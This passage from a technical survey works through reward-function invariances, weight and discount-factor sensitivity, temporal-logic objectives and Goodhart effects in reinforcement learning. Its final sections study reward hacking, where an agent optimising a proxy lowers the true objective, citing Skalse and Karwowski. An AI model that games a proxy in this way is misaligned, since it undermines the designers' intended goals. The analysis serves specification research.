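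In a known environment, a designer can also redistribute an action's reward among its possible next states, as long as the expected reward stays the same. According to *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function contains 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Removing shaping and redistribution leaves 10 × 3 = 30 independent numbers, and fixing the overall scale leaves 29. This redundancy weakens both the relocation objection and the complaint that hand-written rewards contain too many numbers, since most of those choices make no difference either.

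### Invariances of graded formulas

Changing units does not change the sign of robustness. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) proves that positive weights on the parts of a formula and on the moments in a time window also leave the sign unchanged.

In the paper's example, there must be a step at which x is at most 0 and y is at least 0. Over four steps, x is 1, −1, −2 and −2, and y is 1, 1, 1 and 2. Without weights, the robustness is 2, reached at the last step. With weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on the steps and 1 and 2 on the conditions, it is 6, reached at the third step. The weights triple the robustness and change the step at which it is reached, but the signal satisfies the formula with or without them.

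A run with positive robustness scores higher than any run that breaks the rules, whatever the weights. Karagulle and colleagues use this property to fit a car's driving style to its owner without ever scoring a rolling stop at a stop sign above a full one.

This guarantee covers single runs but not the average robustness that Bozkurt and colleagues warn against maximising. Suppose a delivery robot's cautious policy has a robustness of 0.5 on every run, set by its distance from people. A reckless policy breaks the distance limit by 0.4 metres on half its runs, and on the other half its smallest margin is 1 m/s of speed, so its average is 0.3. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour changes the speed margin to 3.6. If the distance margin on those good runs is above 3.6 metres, the reckless policy's average rises to 1.6 and overtakes the cautious policy's 0.5, although no run's robustness has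 changed sign.

Similarly, discounted "eventually" ranks single runs by how soon the event happens, whatever the value of λ between 0 and 1. If outcomes don't depend on chance and "eventually delivered" is the whole specification, the agent takes the fastest route whether λ is 0.5 or 0.999. The value of λ matters once outcomes depend on chance or the specification includes a competing clause, as in the courier and guard examples.

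Competition can also arise within a single formula. Alur and colleagues show that for "eventually always p", a stretch of m steps with p that begins at step n is worth λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ). The discount rate λ₁ favours early stretches, while λ₂ favours long ones. Suppose p holds for the first 5 steps in one run and for 20 steps from step 5 in another. With both rates at 0.9, the later, longer stretch is worth more (0.52 against 0.41), but with both at 0.7, the earlier one is (0.83 against 0.17).

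### Corners and cones

Changing a weight affects behaviour only at certain values of that weight. In a finite MDP with a fixed discount factor, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the resulting geometry to explain Goodhart effects.

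The frequencies of each policy are the coordinates of a point. Mixing two policies gives a point on the line between their points, so the points for all policies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Each corner is a deterministic policy. A reward function is a direction, and the optimal policy is the point farthest in that direction. This point is a corner unless there is a tie.

A slight change in the reward direction usually leaves the same corner optimal. If a corner is optimal for two reward functions, it is also optimal for their sum and for any positive multiple of either, so the directions that favour it form a cone. A policy that is optimal at two values of a weight is therefore optimal at every value in between. Once the direction leaves the cone, another corner becomes optimal.

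Suppose a specification has two clauses, and k is the weight of the second relative to the first. Policy A scores 10 on the first clause and 0 on the second, policy B scores 7 and 6, and policy C scores 0 and 9. Their total scores are 10, 7 + 6k and 9k:

| k | A (10, 0) | B (7, 6) | C (0, 9) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 8.5 | 2.25 | A |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 | 5.4 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 9 | B |
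| 2 | 10 | 19 | 18 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 27 | C |

B overtakes A at k = 0.5, and C overtakes B at k = 7/3, or about 2.33. The agent would therefore behave identically whether an author considered the second clause a little over half as important as the first or twice as important. Arguing about whether k should be 1 or 2 would be a waste of time here, but the choice between 0.4 and 0.6 matters because it determines whether the agent prefers A or B.

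The jumps can be large in practice. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) models when a hospital should move patients to intensive care before their condition worsens. In one version of the model, raising one reward parameter from 240 to 260 changed the best policy from number 8 to number 4 in a series of threshold rules. When a change in the rewards did not move the threshold, the hospital's simulated results stayed the same.

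Some policies are not optimal for any weight. If B scored 4 on both clauses, it would beat A only if k were above 1.5 and C only if k were below 0.8. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that prefers a site with some of two minerals to richer sites with only one, a preference that may be impossible to express with any pair of weights. The graded "and" can express it. If the scores are the clauses' values on single runs, the minimum is 4 for B and 0 for A and C. B still has the highest minimum if either clause is multiplied by a positive number, so in this case the logic gives the right policy without a weight.

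The cone argument applies to a formula that scores a weighted average of clauses over the whole run. If a clause needs memory, the states of its machine become part of the environment. The argument does not cover changes to the discount factor, because they change the polytope, although values very close to 1 are a partial exception.

It also fails for an average inside an "always", as in the scheduler's formula. Let w be the weight of "grant" and 1 − w the weight of "next grant". One scheduler answers some requests with a one-step grant and others one step late, so its value is the smaller of w and 1 − w. Another grants every request in full with probability 0.4 and otherwise grants nothing, so it averages 0.4. The first scheduler is better when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second is better outside that range. A designer who tested only w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 would find the same policy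 both times and could wrongly conclude that w doesn't matter.

### When behaviour changes but little is lost

A wrong weight can change the policy but lower the true score only slightly. Suppose the true weight k is 0.45 and the author writes 0.55. The agent then chooses B, which scores 10.3 under the written weight, compared with 10 for A. Under the true weight, B scores 9.7, which is 0.3 less than A. But the agent behaves very differently, scoring 7 instead of 10 on the first clause and 6 instead of 0 on the second.

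*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper on training language models, describes the same contrast in general terms. If no reward changes by more than some amount, the best achievable return changes by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and reward changes of up to 0.01, the best achievable return changes by at most 1. Changes in the optimal policy have no such limit, because a tiny change in reward can decide between two actions that were almost tied.

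Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, makes behaviour change gradually. Suppose the agent chooses among the three policies with probabilities proportional to e raised to their scores. Its probability of choosing B rises from 42 percent at k = 0.45 to 57 percent at k = 0.55, instead of jumping from 0 to 100 percent. At k = 0.45, it scores 0.14 points less on average than if it always chose the best policy, because it often chooses a worse one.

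In tasks with continuous actions, a weight may have no insensitivity range. Suppose a robot moving at speed v scores v − kv²/2, where the second term stands for discomfort. Its best speed is 1/k, so every change in k changes its behaviour. If the true k is 1 and the author writes 1.1, the robot moves 9 percent slower than it should but loses only 0.8 percent of its score.

Whether a small loss is acceptable depends on how much the designer trusts the scoring. The figure of 0.3 is correct only if the true objective is a weighted sum of these two clauses. If the first clause stands for safety and the designer got its form wrong as well as its weight, a drop from 10 to 7 could be serious.

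### A general bound on the loss

Let J be the true objective, Ĵ the proxy, and U the largest gap between them over all policies. If π* is the best policy for the true objective and π̂ the best for the proxy, then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + U ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + U ≤ J(π̂) + 2U

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher on the proxy than π̂. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore loses at most 2U. *STARC* proves this bound and shows that U is at most the largest difference between the two reward functions, divided by 1 − γ.

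With a true weight of 0.45 and a written weight of 0.55, the gaps are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C. The bound is therefore 1.8, six times the actual loss. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive a sharper bound with two parts:

- The largest amount by which the proxy overestimates any policy. Here that is 0.9, for C.
- How far a policy falls short of the best, plus the amount by which the proxy underestimates it, for whichever policy makes this sum smallest. B falls short by 0.3 and the proxy overestimates it by 0.6, so the sum is −0.3.

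Together they limit the loss to 0.6. Overestimates matter more than underestimates in this bound, because the designer needs only one good policy whose score is not too low, but needs every policy's score not to be much too high.

The factor-of-two bound is useless when 2U is at least as large as the difference in return between the best and worst policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. Two reward functions that differ by up to 0.5 per step may then have a U of 50, which gives a bound of 100. A bound of 20 would also be useless if every policy earned between 90 and 100.

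A difference in scale can also make the bound too loose to be useful. If the author doubles both weights in the three-policy example, the agent still chooses B, but the largest gap rises to 10.9 and the bound to 21.8, more than twice the best possible score. The metrics in *STARC* avoid this by removing shaping and redistribution and then putting both rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

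A designer can calculate U only if the true objective is known or lies within a known family. When only the weight k is in doubt, the gap for each policy is the error in k times the policy's score on the second clause. If the specification omits something important, the designer can't calculate the gap. On the policy that Osei's robot learned, the proxy was 23 and the true objective was 0, so the bound is at least 46, although there were only four patches of dirt to deliver.

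### How to compute an insensitivity range

For a single weight in a small, known environment, a designer can find the range exactly:

1. Choose a value of k and solve for the optimal policy.
2. For each state and each other action, compare following the policy with taking that action once and then following the policy. Both returns are straight-line functions of k.
3. Find the values of k at which any of these deviations begins to pay. The nearest one below the chosen value and the nearest one above it are the ends of the range.
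4. Move just past either end and solve again to find the neighbouring policy.

With 10 states and 4 actions, this takes 30 comparisons, even though there are more than a million deterministic policies. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) divides a parameter's values in this way, so that one policy is optimal between each pair of neighbouring "critical points".

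Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, extend the method to several constants. The comparisons then define a region in the space of reward functions, and their algorithm crosses each boundary in turn to find the policy on the other side. They warn that the sensitivity analysis in standard linear programming software is not enough, because it varies only one number at a time.

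In the three-policy example, suppose the first clause also has a weight, a, and that a and k both start at 1. Policy B stays optimal if only a changes and stays between 0.43 and 2, or if only k changes and stays between 0.5 and 2.33. But if both change, B may no longer be optimal even when each weight is within its range. At a = 1.9 and k = 0.6, for example, A scores 19 and B scores 16.9.

Thresholds, time bounds and discount rates don't enter the return as simple multipliers, and many environments are too large to solve exactly. The usual alternative is a sweep, which repeats the calculation or the training at a series of values. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) compares a sweep with an exact method on a model of patients who are healthy, sick or dead. The sweep showed only that a treatment stops being cost-effective somewhere between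 0.7 and 0.8, while the exact method put that point very close to 0.7. The paper also varies eight constants at once. Almost nobody does this with a sweep, according to the paper, and trying ten values of each constant would take 100 million runs.

A sweep with trained agents can also show a difference that the constant did not cause. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves that a weaker and a stronger version of a specification can share perfect optimal policies. Agents trained on the two versions may then differ only because of how the algorithm broke a tie. The same can happen with two values of a constant, so the designer should score each agent under both values before concluding that the constant caused the difference.

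If the plausible values fall on both sides of a boundary, the designer can look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, the criterion that Oh and Kim use. Suppose k lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Compared with the best policy, A could lose up to 0.6 (at k = 0.6), and B could lose the same amount (at k = 0.4). Choosing between them by coin toss at the start of each run limits the expected loss to 0.3. Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

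## Can a designer know in advance that a number is safe?

All the methods for computing an insensitivity range require a known environment. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to learn the transition probabilities by acting, so the designer has to choose a discount rate before anyone knows its insensitivity range.

### Two routes and one formula

Suppose a courier robot can take a safe route, which always reaches the destination at step 50, or a short one, which reaches it at step 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives. The designer wants to maximize the chance of arrival and writes "eventually delivered" with discount rate λ. The safe route has value λ⁵⁰ and the short one has expected value 0.9λ⁵. The robot takes the safe route only if λ⁴⁵ is above 0.9, so λ must exceed 0.9^(1/45), or about 0.9977.

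In a building where the short route succeeds with probability 0.99, λ must exceed about 0.9998. A designer who settled on 0.998 in the first building and then moved the robot to the second would get a robot that takes the short route and loses one parcel in a hundred. The threshold also rises with the length of the detour:

| Short route succeeds with probability | λ needed if the safe route takes 45 extra steps | λ needed if it takes 450 extra steps |
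|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.9985 |
| 0.9 | 0.9977 | 0.9998 |
| 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.99998 |
| 0.999 | 0.99998 | 0.999998 |

No fixed λ below 1 works in every environment, because a short route could always have a chance of success between λ⁴⁵ and 1. Every row of the table uses the same formula, so the insensitivity range is a property of the environment, not the formula. A hand-written reward of 1 on delivery has the same thresholds for γ. In the two-action example of Littman and colleagues, the "until" formula avoided the problem only because the direct action was worth exactly 0 at every rate.

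*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) derives a threshold of the same form for ordinary rewards. An agent can stay at a distraction that gives a reward of r per step, or walk D steps to a place that gives R per step. It leaves only if γ exceeds the D-th root of r/R. If R is twice r, the threshold is 0.933 for a walk of 10 steps and 0.993 for a walk of 100. A designer who knows D, r and R can compute the threshold, but often doesn't know D or R in advance because finding the better place is the agent's task.

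A designer who accepts a small loss needs to know less. Let P be the arrival probability of the safest policy and T the average number of steps it takes when it arrives. Its discounted value is at least λᵀP, because variation in the arrival time n can only raise the average of λⁿ. No policy's discounted value exceeds its arrival probability, so the policy that maximises discounted value arrives with probability at least λᵀP. With T = 50 and λ = 0.999, the agent gives up at most 4.9 percent of the best achievable chance. An upper limit on T is enough to choose λ, but T also depends on the transition probabilities. If the safest policy takes 5,000 steps on average, the guarantee for the same λ falls below 1 percent of the best achievable chance.

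### Blackwell optimality

In any single finite MDP, some discount factor is high enough. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that at least one policy is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1, a property now called Blackwell optimality. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarise the proof:

1. For a fixed policy, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
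2. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio. It is therefore zero either everywhere or at finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there are finitely many values of γ at which any two of them change order. Above the largest of these values, the ranking stays the same all the way to 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which the optimal policies no longer change. It is about 0.9977 in the first building and 0.9998 in the second. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the interval from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

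The theorem covers discounted rewards in a fixed finite MDP, but not every discounted formula. For the robot that had to guard a gate and also deliver a parcel, the best departure time keeps getting later as λ approaches 1, so there is no value of λ above which the best policy stays the same.

Testing a few values is also an unreliable way to find the threshold. A policy can be optimal at two discount factors but not at one between them, which cannot happen with the weight in a weighted sum. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any finite set of discount factors, there is an MDP in which the optimal policy alternates between two policies, switching at those points.

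This can happen even with "eventually delivered". Suppose the safe route begins at a side door that is open one time in five. If the door is open, the robot arrives at step 1, and otherwise at step 50. The short route still takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot prefers the safe route when λ is below about 0.69, the short route when λ is between about 0.69 and 0.997, and the safe route again above that. A designer who tested 0.6 and 0.999 would see the safe route both times. If the designer then chose 0.99 as a compromise, the robot would take the short route and fail to deliver one parcel in ten.

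Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a discount factor that is certain to be high enough. It uses the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator for all the probabilities and rewards. For the original two-route environment, which can be written with 56 states and a denominator of 10, the formula guarantees the right policy only if γ is within about 10⁻¹⁶⁶³¹ of 1, although 0.998 is enough. They point out that linear programming can still solve an MDP with such a discount factor in polynomial time, but this requires knowing the MDP. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) improves on bounds of this kind and extends them to two-player games.

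If the designer can list all the environments in advance, any discount factor γ above the largest of their individual thresholds works for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this argument for a finite set of reasoning problems, treating each as an MDP of limited length. The argument fails for an open-ended family, such as buildings where the short route's chance of success may be any number below 1.

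### Translations that need a discount close to 1

The usual translation of plain LTL into discounted rewards uses an automaton with accepting states, which a run must visit infinitely often to satisfy the formula. The agent earns a reward at each visit.

*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) proves a typical guarantee. If some policy satisfies the formula, there is a threshold γ* such that maximising the discounted reward with any discount factor γ above γ* produces a policy that satisfies the formula. The proof shows that γ* exists but gives no way to calculate it without knowing the environment. In the paper's experiment, where a robot had to keep entering two rooms while avoiding four others, γ was simply set to 0.95.

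Their theorem also counts a policy as satisfying the formula if its probability of doing so is above 0. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) promise the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, provided the designer uses "appropriate dependent reward and discount functions". The similar guarantee in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* covers only finite state and action spaces.

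*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows with an example how much the difference between these guarantees matters. Action A leads to an accepting state on every second step, forever. With probability α, action B leads to one on every step, forever; otherwise it never leads to one. With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses B whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.6, B is worth 12 and A only 10.3. The agent therefore chooses B and fails 40 percent of the time, although A would always succeed.

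Voloshin and colleagues' formula implies that any discount factor γ below 1/α − 1 avoids this mistake, although they write that none does. This threshold is 0.67 for α = 0.6 and 0.11 for α = 0.9. With this reward, moving γ closer to 1 makes the problem worse.

Their solution, eventual discounting, multiplies later rewards by γ only when the agent is in an accepting state, so the time between visits does not reduce the return. Every run that satisfies the formula earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Action A is then worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses A at every γ. This also solves the two-route problem, because a failed delivery never reaches an accepting state and earns 0. However, the agent becomes indifferent between arriving at step 50 and at step 5,000.

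The choice of γ still matters if a run can visit accepting states many times and then fail. A run that fails after k visits earns a share 1 − γᵏ of the maximum. Suppose a guard robot has to keep returning to a gate. One plan makes exactly 100 visits and then always breaks down. The other keeps returning forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise never reaches the gate, so it earns 60 percent of the maximum on average. At γ = 0.99 the first plan earns 63 percent, so the agent chooses it even though it never satisfies the formula. At γ = 0.999 the first plan earns under 10 percent, and the agent correctly chooses the second.

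Voloshin and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of satisfying the formula is at most 2m log(1/γ) below the best achievable, where m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. With m = 100, the bound is about 0.2 at γ = 0.999, but about 2 at γ = 0.99, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In a finite environment m is finite, but it depends on the transition probabilities. With infinitely many policies m may be infinite, and some bad policies then look like good ones for an extremely long time.

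### What a finite number of samples can show

A designer could avoid the question by using plain LTL and having the agent learn the environment first, but it is hard to know when the agent has learned enough. Researchers call a learning algorithm probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with high probability, at most N of the policies it outputs are not near-optimal. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the formula, the tolerance and the allowed chance of failure, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

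No PAC algorithm exists for LTL in general. Littman and colleagues explain why with a second two-action example, which Alur and colleagues also use. An agent in a safe state has to satisfy "always safe". One action never leaves the safe state, and the other leaves it permanently with probability δ at each step, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Repeating the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1, while repeating the second satisfies it with probability 0, however small δ is.

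The agent can tell the two actions apart only by seeing a slip. In 1,000 tries of the slippery action, it has a 37 percent chance of seeing no slips if δ is 0.001, and a 99.9 percent chance if δ is one in a million. For any number of tries fixed in advance, some δ is small enough that the two actions will probably look the same.

Discounting solves this because a slip too rare to notice has little effect on an action's value. Littman and colleagues give the value of repeating the slippery action as (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + δ), where λ is the probability that "always" does not expire at a given step. With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the action is worth 0.99, almost as much as the safe one. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm even when the operators have different rates.

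The closer λ is to 1, the more precisely the agent has to know δ. Littman and colleagues put the greatest sensitivity of the value to an error in δ at 1/(1 − μ)², where μ in this passage stands for the survival probability λ. That figure appears to leave out the numerator of their formula, whose slope is at most 1/(1 − λ). This is still 10 at λ = 0.9 and 1,000 at λ = 0.999. The last column of the table shows how many tries the agent needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one slip that is just frequent enough to cost 0.01:

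| λ | Value of an action that slips with probability 0.001 | Slip probability that costs 0.01 | Tries needed to see such a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 1 (plain "always") | 0 | any above 0 | no fixed number is enough |

A designer who wants the formula to mean nearly what it means in plain LTL therefore needs more training time. The courier in the second building needed a λ of 0.9998. At that value, the agent would need about 1.5 million tries to detect a slip that lowers its score by 0.01.

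### Learning without a fixed discount

Another approach is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, which uses no discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL formula has a reward machine for which the policies with the highest average reward are the most likely to satisfy the formula, whatever the transition probabilities.

A reward without memory cannot do this. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit does not change the long-run average reward, so a car that never visits the station earns the same average. The reward machine records the visit. More generally, it gives a reward of 1 per step once the run has reached states where the agent can satisfy the formula forever, provided the agent follows one prescribed way of staying in them.

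Since the designer may not know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition the agent has seen so far. This makes the machine exponentially large. If the environment and automaton together have 10 states and the agent has 2 actions, there are 200 conceivable transitions and up to 2²⁰⁰ different sets of seen transitions.

The paper again uses discounting to learn from this machine, but raises the discount factor in stages. At stage k, the agent solves the problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k to within a tolerance of 1/k, and fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities sum to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Eventually the failures stop, the discount factor passes the Blackwell threshold, and the tolerance becomes small enough that every policy the agent learns from then on is optimal.

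In the two-route example, the discount factor is too low until about stage 430 if the short route succeeds with probability 0.9, and until about stage 4,480 if the probability is 0.99. A designer who doesn't know this probability can't tell whether the discount factor is high enough yet. No algorithm can remove this uncertainty in general, because average-reward objectives are not PAC-learnable either.

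*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) presents a method that learns directly from average rewards instead of solving the sequence of discounted problems, and it doesn't restart the agent between runs. The method covers only absolute liveness formulas, which no finite beginning can make false. This includes "always eventually at the gate" but excludes "always safe".

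*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses neither rewards nor discounts. It treats tasks of the form "eventually reach the target", to which other LTL tasks can be reduced. PAC learning is possible for these tasks if the designer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. The paper's algorithm starts with a guess of 1/2 for this probability and halves the guess at each stage, along with the tolerance and the allowed chance of failure. Once the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, a near-optimal policy has to be optimal. In the two-route example, this happens at stage 4 if the short route succeeds with probability 0.9 and at stage 7 if it succeeds with probability 0.99.

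Palasamudram and colleagues describe their guarantee as stronger than the one from 2024, although the 2024 theorem also guarantees that every policy after some finite stage is optimal. Their clearer contribution is to express that stage in terms of the environment's properties and to test an implementation. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies settled at their final success rate at stage 2 in the median case. But on the benchmark they describe in detail, the agent found an optimal policy long before the computed upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability could confirm it, because the bounds only began to converge around stage 16.

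## Does insensitivity to the constants prevent Goodhart effects?

Suppose a designer does establish a wide insensitivity range. If the true objective is the written formula with a different value of the constant from that range, an agent that fully optimises the written formula ends up with the best policy for the true objective, though its true score may dip along the way. However, agents often stop short of the optimum, and the true objective may be something that no value of the constant can express.

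### An experiment with mixed rewards

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy ends up lowering the true return. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of their values to zero. R₀ served as the true reward, and the ten proxies in each run were mixtures of the two:

R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1

This amounts to giving a second clause a relative weight of t/(1 − t) when its true weight is 0, so each run sweeps over one free constant.

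The environments were square grids, grids with a cliff where the agent could slip, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. Karwowski and colleagues computed the agents' policies directly instead of training them by trial and error, and varied the policies from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy. They rescaled the true return so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, then measured how far it had fallen from its peak by the time the policy was nearly optimal for the proxy. (Their printed definition subtracts the other way round.) The return had fallen in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases.

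That percentage depends on how they made the proxies. At t = 1 the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, and few designers would write such a proxy. The measure also counts runs in which the true return falls from the start, without the initial rise of a Goodhart effect. In a follow-up on random environments, drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward (a correlation of 0.29). Short-sighted agents had slightly smaller drops, and the number of states made no significant difference.

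### Why the true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops using the polytope of visit frequencies, whose corners are deterministic policies. An agent that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises too. Then the agent hits a side of the polytope and has to turn.

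Suppose x and y are changes in two visit frequencies from a random starting policy, and neither can exceed 1. The proxy is x + 0.5y and the true objective is x − 0.5y. The steepest route raises x twice as fast as y until x reaches its limit, and after that only y can grow:

| Point on the route | x | y | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
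| Proxy's optimum | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The true return can fall along a side only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that side. Here the first angle is 53 degrees and the second is 27 degrees. After each turn, the agent gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, and the true return becomes more likely to fall.

An insensitivity range rules out a drop in true return at the end of this route. As long as the same corner is best for both the true reward and the proxy, the route ends at that corner, where the true return is highest. In a two-state example that Karwowski and colleagues plot, the drop appears when the proxy is far enough from the true reward that a different corner becomes optimal.

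Their remedy is to stop early. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the next stretch would gain proxy reward at less than sin θ times the rate, per unit of distance, of an unobstructed climb. In the example, the second stretch gains 0.45 times as much per unit as the first. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 0.8, so the agent stops at the turn and keeps its 0.75, but with θ = 20°, the threshold is 0.34 and the agent continues.

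In the experiments, where θ was the exact angle, early stopping removed every drop in true return, but it also stopped many agents whose true return was still rising. The average loss of true reward was about 10 percent in the random environments, 20 percent in the trees and 44 percent in the cliff grids. Losses varied widely, with half of the random environments losing almost nothing and a quarter of the cliff runs losing more than 70 percent. The guarantee fails if θ is too small, and the agent gives up more reward than it needs to if θ is too large. Correcting for a badly chosen constant this way therefore requires another constant, which few designers could estimate without some way to evaluate the true objective.

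### The same optimum with a different ranking

The three policies from the earlier weighting example show what can happen to an agent that stops short of the optimum. Policy B is the best whenever the relative weight k of the second clause is between 0.5 and 2.33. The brackets give each policy's scores on the two clauses:

| k | A (10, 0) | B (7, 6) | C (0, 9) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 9 | B, A, C |
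| 2 | 10 | 19 | 18 | B, C, A |

Suppose the true weight is 1 and the author writes 2. B scores highest under both weights, but A and C rank in opposite orders. If an agent has not yet found B, switching from A to C raises its written score from 10 to 18 but lowers its true score from 10 to 9.

A larger error inside the range can do harm for most of training. Suppose the true weight is 0.6 and the author writes 2.3, so that B is still the best policy under both. The agent chooses among the three policies with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), where the temperature T falls as it optimises harder:

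| Temperature T | Average written score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| very high (random choice) | 17.17 | 8.67 |
| 10 | 19.18 | 8.30 |
| 3 | 20.60 | 8.07 |
| 1 | 20.75 | 8.13 |
| 0.1 | 20.77 | 9.20 |
| close to 0 | 20.80 | 10.60 |

The measure that Karwowski and colleagues use would record no drop here, because the true score ends at its highest value. But at T = 1, the written score is within 0.05 of its maximum while the true score is still lower than if the agent chose at random. An engineer who stops training when the written score levels off would probably stop near T = 1.

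### When can no such reversal happen?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never lower its true score. A reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other, but it is useless, and the paper calls it trivial.

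Their main theorem is that, over all stochastic policies in a finite environment, a non-trivial proxy and a non-trivial true reward are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If it can also choose at random, they sometimes do. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards, whereas always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

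The proof is short for agents that can remember the past. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy lies 40 percent of the way from worst to best on the true reward and 60 percent of the way on the proxy. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between the best and worst policies lies at 50 percent on both. It beats the third policy on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. For two rewards to be unhackable, every policy must therefore lie at the same point on both scales, which makes the rewards equivalent.

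Memoryless agents cannot remember the result of a coin toss, so for them Skalse and colleagues use the fact that returns are weighted sums of visit frequencies. Unless two such sums increase in the same direction, some small change in the visit frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

Even among good policies, the ranking can depend on k. Suppose two agents both follow B nine times in ten, and otherwise the first follows A and the second follows C. The first scores higher with k = 1 (12.7 to 12.6), but the second scores higher with k = 2 (18.9 to 18.1). Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when restricted to policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, or to nearly deterministic policies.

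The theorem is less strict for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. For these sets, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, unless the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception as a small correction to the original result. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie. In the three-policy example, A and C tie when k rises from 1 to 10/9, and B is still ahead of both.

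An insensitivity range thus depends on what has to stay the same. If the true weight is 1, the author can write anything from 0.5 to 2.33 without changing the best policy. Keeping A, B and C in the same order requires a weight between 0.5 and 1.11. Keeping all random mixtures of the three in the same order as well requires a weight of exactly 1.

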